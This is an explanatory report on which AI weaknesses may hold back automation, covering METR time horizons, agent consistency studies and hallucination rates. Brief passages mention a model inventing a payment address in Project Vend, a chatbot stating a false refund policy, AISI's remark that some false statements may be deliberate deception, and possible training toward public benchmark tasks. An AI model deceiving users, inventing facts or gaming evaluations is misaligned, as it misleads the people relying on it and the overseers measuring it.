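# Persistent AI weaknesses and forecasts of what will hold back automation

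## What does it mean to forecast an AI weakness as a bottleneck?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly since 2022, yet some of their faults have persisted through every new version. They still state false things as fact and lose track during long tasks, though developers have spent years on both problems. Anyone who forecasts how soon AI will take over jobs, or AI research itself, has to assume either that such faults will stay and hold back everything around them, that they will fade at roughly the present rate, or that someone will find a fix that removes them within a year. The choice matters a good deal because most jobs need all of their parts done, so one part that AI does badly can keep a person in the job.

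One example from medicine is the systematic review, in which researchers collect everything published on a question, discard what does not qualify, extract the numbers and combine them. This typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. In June 2025 Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues posted *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which tests a workflow called otto-SR. They used it to reproduce and update twelve reviews from Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. In a conference abstract with the same title, they said this took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by the usual method. In a separate comparison, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant articles, while graduate-level human researchers found 81.7%.

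In *The Shape of AI*, a late 2025 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, points out that the system could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. Human reviewers routinely do both. He says these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors but were enough to keep an expert in the process.

Humans had more left to do than send a few emails. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) excerpts a *Nature* story in which Justin Clark of Bond University said that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks of a review. It did not design the review, search for the studies or write up the results. (A revision of the otto-SR paper adds a third task, judging each study's risk of bias.) Two human reviewers also checked every discrepancy in the Cochrane test. A survey of the field, *Automation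 of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, cites evaluations in which language models working on their own could not search or screen reliably enough for a systematic review. Those results are hard to reconcile with otto-SR's scores, unless much of its performance came from the workflow around the model.

### Weaknesses and bottlenecks

A weakness is something models do badly, while a bottleneck is a task or requirement that limits the output of a whole job or research programme however well the rest goes. The missing emails were a bottleneck but hardly a weakness. A language model can write a polite request for data, but otto-SR lacked a mailbox and permission to use it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, separate the model from the system around it, which includes tools and interfaces. The email problem belongs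 to the system. Connecting a mail account would solve part of it, but otto-SR would still have to wait for busy authors to reply.

Many bottlenecks would remain even if AI models were perfect. In Mollick's example of drug discovery, AI might propose ten times as many good candidates, but someone would still have to recruit, dose and monitor patients for clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration still requires human review of applications. Systematic reviews have a similar rule. The New Republic reports that Cochrane and three other review organisations issued a joint statement in November 2025 that keeps human reviewers responsible for the output and requires them to test any AI tool before relying on it. AI research may also have such a bottleneck. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*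 (2026).

A weakness can also exist without holding up automation. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave an example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. A year earlier, the best models that could read images were answering about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Few jobs involve counting line crossings, and this weakness by itself doesn't keep any job from being automated, though it might be a symptom of poor vision that matters elsewhere.

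Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", and some think it will stop mattering. Mollick describes a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI ability expands until even its weakest points exceed human ability. On that view, a model may stay much worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics and still run the machine better than any person.

Morris and colleagues offer a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. That gives a number *z*, which they cap at some limit such as 3 so that extreme scores do not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks:

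*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, so *J* is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and *J* falls to 0.91. The example only illustrates the method, since two tasks are too few to support conclusions about models in general. A low *J* doesn't mean a model is capable, because a model that was equally bad at everything would have a *J* of zero. Automation depends on whether the model's weakest necessary skill has reached the level the job demands, so forecasts of automation should track that skill rather than how even the model's skills are.

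Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that the level of capability a job demands is a property of the work. They compare it to the height of the bar in a high jump. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of past attempts is little help in predicting the next one unless one also knows how high the bars were. Job demands also shift as organisations change their practices, but they think this happens much more slowly than AI changes. A forecast that some weakness will be a bottleneck therefore combines two forecasts, one of what AI will be able to do and one of what the job will demand.

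### Which weaknesses are persistent

Every new model has faults, but most of them don't need a long-range forecast. A weakness is persistent if developers have put a large, direct effort into fixing it over several years and it still matters enough in use that people arrange their work around it. The email gap doesn't qualify, because connecting a tool is not a research problem that has resisted years of effort. The line-crossing puzzle probably doesn't matter enough in use to qualify.

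For a list of candidates, a useful place to look is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, describe the position as of September 2025 and name eight limitations that stand between current systems and the automation of most cognitive work. The institute's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), has six headings:

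- Tasks that are hard to verify. Software can check a proof or a program, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. A business strategy may take years to show its worth, and even then the credit is hard to assign.
- Tasks that take people a long time, where a system has to stay on course for hours, days or weeks and correct itself along the way.
- Complex environments. In Project Vend the AI company Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small shop, which did not turn a profit.
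- Reliability, including hallucination and misplaced confidence.
- Adaptability, or learning on the job. Some of the experts thought human-level AI impossible without "continual learning", in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release.
- Original insight. Most of the experts agreed that the failure to produce scientifically valuable new ideas was a major shortcoming.

The list leans towards optimism about scaling, because AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect more computing power and larger training runs for language models to be enough for human-level AI. People who think the field needs a new approach might have named deeper obstacles, or doubted that scaling will overcome these ones. Still, even a group inclined to optimism named many obstacles. The list is also a year old, and some of the weaknesses on it have changed since. On adaptability, for instance, *Continual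 Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already in wide use, while methods that change the model itself after release are still under research.

Two of these weaknesses pass all three tests and affect almost every kind of office work. The first is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. Toner recounts that during Project Vend, Claude sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up. This small error meant the shop did not receive the money. Ignorance is not the only possible cause of hallucination. AISI notes that training may reward confident claims, and that some false statements may even be deliberate deception. The cause matters to a forecaster because a change in training could fix a fault in what it rewards, whereas a limit on how well models can judge their own knowledge might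 take much longer to overcome.

The other is unreliability on long tasks. Small errors accumulate over many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A four-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can be relied on to do half a day's work unsupervised.

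A weakness can improve quickly and still be present, which makes it easy to mistake for one that isn't improving. Suppose a model makes something up in 20% of its answers, and developers halve that rate every year. After five years the rate is about 0.6%. It has fallen more than thirtyfold, but a critic can still find fresh examples every week. Whether the rate is low enough depends on the task. A pharmacist would notice the remaining errors, but someone brainstorming product names would not. Mollick writes that hallucinations in real models have become rarer but still rule out tasks that require complete accuracy. Memory was also a weakness when he wrote, but it had improved very little.

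### Assisting a worker and replacing one

How much a remaining weakness matters depends on whether AI assists a worker or replaces one. When AI assists, a person checks its results and answers for them, so its mistakes take up checking time. If the employer removes that person, the mistakes they used to catch stay in the finished work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expects AI to replace people in some activities and to work usefully alongside them in others, where their strengths differ. Otto-SR is an extremely powerful assistant. It may well affect employment by reducing the number of people a review needs, but a review would still need some people.

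Full replacement does not always require fewer errors. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictability matters more than the raw success rate. If a system fails only on tasks of a known type, a company can send those to a person and automate the rest. If its failures follow no pattern, the company must either have someone check everything, which removes most of the saving, or accept a risk it cannot assess. They conclude that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with erratic failures. So hallucination could stop being a bottleneck in some jobs even if models still hallucinate, provided they learn to signal when they might be wrong.

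### Three forecasts

Toner argues that AI may keep getting better and also "keep sucking in important ways". She is responding to people who expect "drop-in remote workers", meaning AI systems that can take over a remote employee's whole job with no adjustment by the employer. One reason she gives is that it is hard to train AI on tasks with no clear measure of success. Another is that some jobs require more context than anyone can paste into a model. For example, a colleague of hers manages grants through several awkward university websites, with guidance that is partly out of date, and has to know whom to call when something fails. She adds that some industries face adversaries who try to trick the AI, and that some work that looks purely mental depends on physical experience.

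Forecasting an AI weakness as a bottleneck is a claim about order and timing. Toner accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, so a weakness "lasts" if it persists beyond the period a planner cares about. For the two years to October 2028, the forecast implies that error rates may fall gradually but firms will still pay people to check AI output wherever a mistake is expensive. New models would improve most where models are already strong.

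Someone who expects steady shrinkage extends the measured trend. AISI did this for long tasks in 2025, using a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. AISI's extrapolation gave month-long tasks, at 50% reliability, by 2030. At that pace, the horizon becomes about eleven times longer in two years. AISI's later estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), was a doubling time of about 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, which would make that horizon about fifty times longer in two years. Steady shrinkage also implies that jobs become automatable in a rough order, starting with those where errors do little harm, and that an attentive observer could anticipate each one. Two or three model generations without progress would be strong evidence against steady shrinkage.

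A sudden end, by contrast, may give no warning. The failure rate could stay flat for eighteen months and then collapse with a single release. A forecaster who expects this can give a probability that the collapse comes within the two years but cannot name the month. The forecast is hard to test because, until the collapse, the flat record also fits the forecast that the weakness will last. A weakness that shrinks steadily can also have a sudden effect on jobs when it drops below what an employer will tolerate. "Sudden" therefore has to describe the change in the weakness itself, or a steady trend will be mistaken for a breakthrough.

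Mollick supports the sudden view with an idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes noticed that progress often stalled on one technical or social problem. He called this a reverse salient, meaning a lagging part that holds back the whole system. Once engineers recognise such a part, they concentrate on it. Mollick thinks AI companies do the same, and cites mathematics, where models improved rapidly after their weakness became an obvious barrier.

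His main example is slide presentations, which AI companies had wanted their models to make. For over a year, the models had been able to read a source and summarise it well, but they made slides by writing code, and the results were rather dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw legible text, which let Google's NotebookLM produce each slide as a single picture. This one improvement in image generation let AI make better use of its existing ability to summarise, although the slides had flaws and users could not yet edit them.

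This is a single case, chosen by someone who already had the theory, and anyone can see garbled lettering in a picture. Hallucination is much harder to spot, so it may be harder for developers to work on. Mollick does not expect the human part of work to vanish. He says consultants would still have to win people over and work out the unwritten rules of a client's office, and that so far every sudden advance has left more places where AI needs people. He therefore predicts both lasting gaps and sudden advances, which is consistent as long as the gaps are not always the same ones. So a forecaster can be nearly certain that AI will have serious weaknesses in 2028 but quite unsure whether hallucination will be one of them.

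## How much have hallucination and long-task unreliability improved?

AI systems have become far better at long tasks since 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the same success rate on tasks of about twelve hours. But models improved very little at getting the same task right every time, and hallucination got worse in at least one new generation before it got better.

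### Long tasks

The figures for long tasks come from METR, which has a collection of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do many of them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For the rest, a researcher usually estimates the length. A model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains how it turns these results into a horizon. It fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

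*P* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

*h* is the 50% horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. *β* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

METR estimated *h* for Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. So an employer who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% has to give it tasks about ten times shorter. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% success because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

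The table shows estimates that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
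| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

These estimates predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but it hardly changes the trend. If Opus 4.5's figure fell by a fifth, growth since GPT-4 would still be about seventyfold, and the doubling time over that period would be only about 5% longer.

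The doubling time depends on the starting date. In the January data, it was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. The old collection of tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

Public data on 80% horizons is patchier. In *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong user tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures of 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. Those figures came from the old collection, so they aren't strictly comparable with Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, but the 80% horizon has clearly risen. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster, which would mean that models can now attempt much harder work, but their reliability on it hasn't improved as much.

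Part of that gap may come from how the curve is fitted. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fitting method flattens the whole curve to accommodate those failures. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to 100% higher.

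The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In a November 2026 re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

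At recent rates, a twofold error amounts to three or four months of progress, so it could invalidate a claim about what a model can do today but would barely affect a forecast for 2028. In a separate January post, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision, though he still believed in the core results (METR, 2026).

Equal ratios may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within that easier range. If Fithian is right, the later growth from one hour to several was a bigger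 achievement than the ratios suggest.

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had human timings for just five of those. None took more than 30 hours. Adjusting for noise in the task lengths could lower Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by 25% to 40%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". This is good evidence that models were still improving, but a lower bound isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

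In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

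The horizon series describes progress on a particular kind of work, because METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right result. The people it timed were also new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and perhaps takes someone who knows the project much less. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models some of its own work tasks. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Ramez Naam makes a broader version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drawing partly on OpenAI's internal data.

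### Repeating a success

A horizon is also an average, so two models with the same horizon can be very different to work with. For example, METR reports in its tracker that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By Prunty and colleagues' reasoning, a company could safely automate the first third only if it could identify those tasks in advance.

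The most thorough study of this problem is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles bookings, cancellations and refunds for an airline's simulated customers. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

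They borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time. The researchers ran every task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changes that shouldn't matter. They reworded each task five ways, changed the format of data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
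- Predictability is whether it knows when it has probably failed. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- Safety is whether it keeps to the rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them. A language model judged this from a record of the agent's actions.

The overall score averages the first three. The group reports safety separately because averaging a rare disaster with many harmless runs could hide it.

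To measure the consistency of outcomes, they take the share *p* of the five runs that succeeded on each task, and average over all *T* tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. The scale is harsh, since a single failure in five runs lowers the score to (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. If two agents both succeed 60% of the time, one that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others has a consistency of 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task has a consistency of 0.04. An agent whose every run was a coin toss would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five tosses often produce lopsided results by luck.

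Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

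The results on predictability are more complicated because they combine two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it reports 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. A model that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

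Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, although nearly all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence scores raised most models' accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. This weakens the case for passing only doubtful cases to a person.

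Rule-following improved more clearly. The most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common failure. Robustness had little room to improve because most models already coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Rewording the instructions still reduced the accuracy of many models, though the latest ones generally did a little better.

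The study is too small to rank individual models with much confidence. With 26 tasks, one task going from five successes to four changes the consistency score by about 0.025. The group also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) for each benchmark, and another might produce quite different results. They minimised randomness where the models allowed it, so models could be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests. The two benchmarks also cover very little of what people want agents to do. Still, progress was slow across all three companies' models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's.

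METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This and the Princeton study's finding can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the METR paper is about reliability within an attempt, while the Princeton study compares one attempt with the next. A model that notices an error halfway through and recovers will finish more long tasks, which raises its average, but it may still take a different route on every attempt and fail on a different set of tasks each time.

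A sufficiently capable model would eventually be both accurate and consistent, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think it has little practical relevance, because current agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

### Hallucination

The Princeton group describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This was not the airline's policy, but the chatbot gave no sign that it might be wrong. The customer bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The group also cites a 2026 Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucination and the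 work of checking for it.

Hallucination is hard to measure because a model can avoid false statements by saying less. A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer, so a developer can reduce wrong answers by making the model either more knowledgeable or more cautious. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

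OpenAI's 2025 results on two tests show how much this matters. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports results on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. *Why language models hallucinate* reports results on SimpleQA, a test made up of short questions with a single right answer. The models could not search the web in either comparison.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
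| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 (newer) | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

(The system card doesn't list declined answers for PersonQA, so the table gives what remains after the other two shares.)

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which produces more correct claims as well as more false ones. That accounts for part of the rise. The share of questions o3 declined was 29 percentage points lower than o1's, while its share of correct answers was 12 points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher. But o3 was also wrong on a larger share of the questions it answered, about 36% compared with 25% for o1. These April 2025 results show that forecasters cannot assume every new generation will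 hallucinate less.

The SimpleQA comparison shows the opposite. GPT-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini (22% against 24%), but it gave almost two-thirds fewer wrong answers because it declined so many more questions. It seems to have chosen them well, since declining at random would have cut its correct answers to about 12%. On short factual questions, at least one model had become much better at identifying questions it would get wrong. The weak discrimination that the Princeton group found on GAIA suggests that this ability does not carry over easily to long research tasks, where an error can come from a misread page or a bad search as well as from missing knowledge.

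SimpleQA's error rates don't represent error rates in everyday use. OpenAI selected the questions partly because GPT-4 had trouble with them. Most real questions are easier, and many products let the model look things up.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* has the best same-year comparison for long answers with search. OpenAI gave its models prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, let them browse the web, and had another model check their factual claims. The share of claims with errors was 65% smaller for GPT-5 in thinking mode than for o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% smaller. These are large improvements for a single generation, but OpenAI was grading its own product with an automatic checker, and o3 was an unusually poor baseline.

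All these results date from 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. They show that hallucination can rise or fall sharply between releases, but not how common it is at the end of 2026.

### Did developers work on these weaknesses?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and rule-following improved because companies trained for them, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. They say consistency and discrimination may have stayed flat because these are harder to improve, or because developers haven't made them a priority yet.

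Their suggestion is reasonable, but if forecasters infer effort only from improvement, they will treat every weakness that hasn't improved as neglected and never identify one that resists effort. Forecasters need evidence of targeting other than the score, such as a developer's stated aims or the use of a training method known to suit the problem.

Hallucination passes this test most clearly. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5 System Card* that one focus of training was reducing factual hallucinations, both with and without browsing. The large drop followed. Hallucination has persisted, but direct work has reduced it.

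There is good evidence that developers also targeted long software tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the results. A program can also check the results of most of METR's original tasks. The method is much harder to apply to work that software cannot check, which may explain why models lag on METR's judgement tasks. If so, the obstacle would be the lack of a good training signal, and more effort with the same method might not help much.

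Developers could also have trained for METR's test, which would make the trend misleading. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old collection had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could have trained towards them without meaning to. METR checks for this by leaving out the tasks whose full text is public, about 15% of them. This changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

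That drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the model had improved at this kind of work, and that a handful of tasks can move the estimate by several hours.

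There is no comparable evidence that developers have worked on consistency. Agent benchmarks usually report accuracy from a single run, so a company gains little in published comparisons by making its model more repeatable. Some users don't want repeatability, such as those who use a model to brainstorm. Rabanser and colleagues add that training for consistency could conflict with the exploration a model needs to find new strategies. But businesses lose money when an agent fails unpredictably, so it's hard to believe that developers have ignored the problem completely.

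It is therefore too early to call consistency a persistent weakness. It might improve quickly once a developer makes it a goal, or it might be very hard to improve. Only the failure of announced work on consistency would show that it is hard to improve, and there is no such case on record so far.

| Measure | Direction | Size of change | Evidence that developers targeted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, software tasks | Much better | From 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6), with wide margins of error | Strong for coding skill, weak for METR's test itself |
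| 80% horizon, software tasks | Better | From 20–25 minutes in mid-2025 to about 70 minutes in early 2026, on different task collections | Strong for coding skill, weak for METR's test itself |
| Wrong answers to short factual questions, no search | Worse, then better | 16% to 33% from o1 to o3; 75% to 26% from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini, mostly through declining | Strong for GPT-5 |
| False claims in long answers with search | Better | 65% smaller share of claims, GPT-5 thinking mode compared with o3 | Strong for GPT-5 |
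| Calibration | Better | Noticeable, but severe overconfidence remains on τ-bench | Weak, inferred from the improvement |
| Rule-following | Better | Much lower violation rates on τ-bench | Weak, inferred from the improvement |
| Tolerance of reworded instructions | Slightly better | Modest, and uneven across models | None found |
| Telling successes from failures | Mixed | Some gain on τ-bench, none or a decline on GAIA | Weak for agent tasks |
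| Consistency of outcomes | Nearly flat | Little change over 24 months of releases | None found |

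## How reliable must each step of a long task be?

An employer who hands over a day's work usually wants it done right far more than half the time, so METR's 50% and 80% horizons stop short of the success rates that matter most for automation. Estimating performance at 99% takes an assumption about how failures build up over a task. The simplest assumption is that a task is a chain of *n* steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *p* whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the result. Two steps then both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

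*P* = *p*ⁿ

A model that gets 90% of steps right finishes about 0.003% of 100-step tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. To finish 99% of them, it could make only about one error in every 10,000 steps.

This arithmetic can make steady progress look like a long stall followed by a jump. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 10% and developers halve it every year.

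| Year | Errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 86% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.08% | 92% | 46% |

In year 1, twenty trials of the 100-step task would have an 89% chance of producing no successes. Three years later, the model would succeed in more than half of its trials. On the 1,000-step task, progress would appear to stall until about year 4. But the number of steps the model can complete half the time doubles every year, from about 7 to 14 to 27, so a forecaster who tracked that number would see steady growth rather than a stall followed by a jump.

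A score near zero on a long task is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving at it. It isn't evidence of progress either, because a model that had stopped improving would also score near zero. Testing shorter versions of the same task would show whether the model is improving.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same from start to finish and that the model never corrects a mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to draw a more hopeful conclusion. If *s* is the success rate someone requires, the longest task a model can manage is

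*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At *s* = 50%, raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% extends *H* from 69 steps to 693. The feasible task becomes ten times longer, even though the gain on a test of single steps is less than one percentage point and looks like diminishing returns.

They then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so failing it means failing to carry out simple instructions repeatedly.

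The first experiment used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. By turn 15, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

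Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the models' reactions to their own earlier mistakes. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models they tried, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect, so length was not the cause for them. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of errors is likely to be followed by more.

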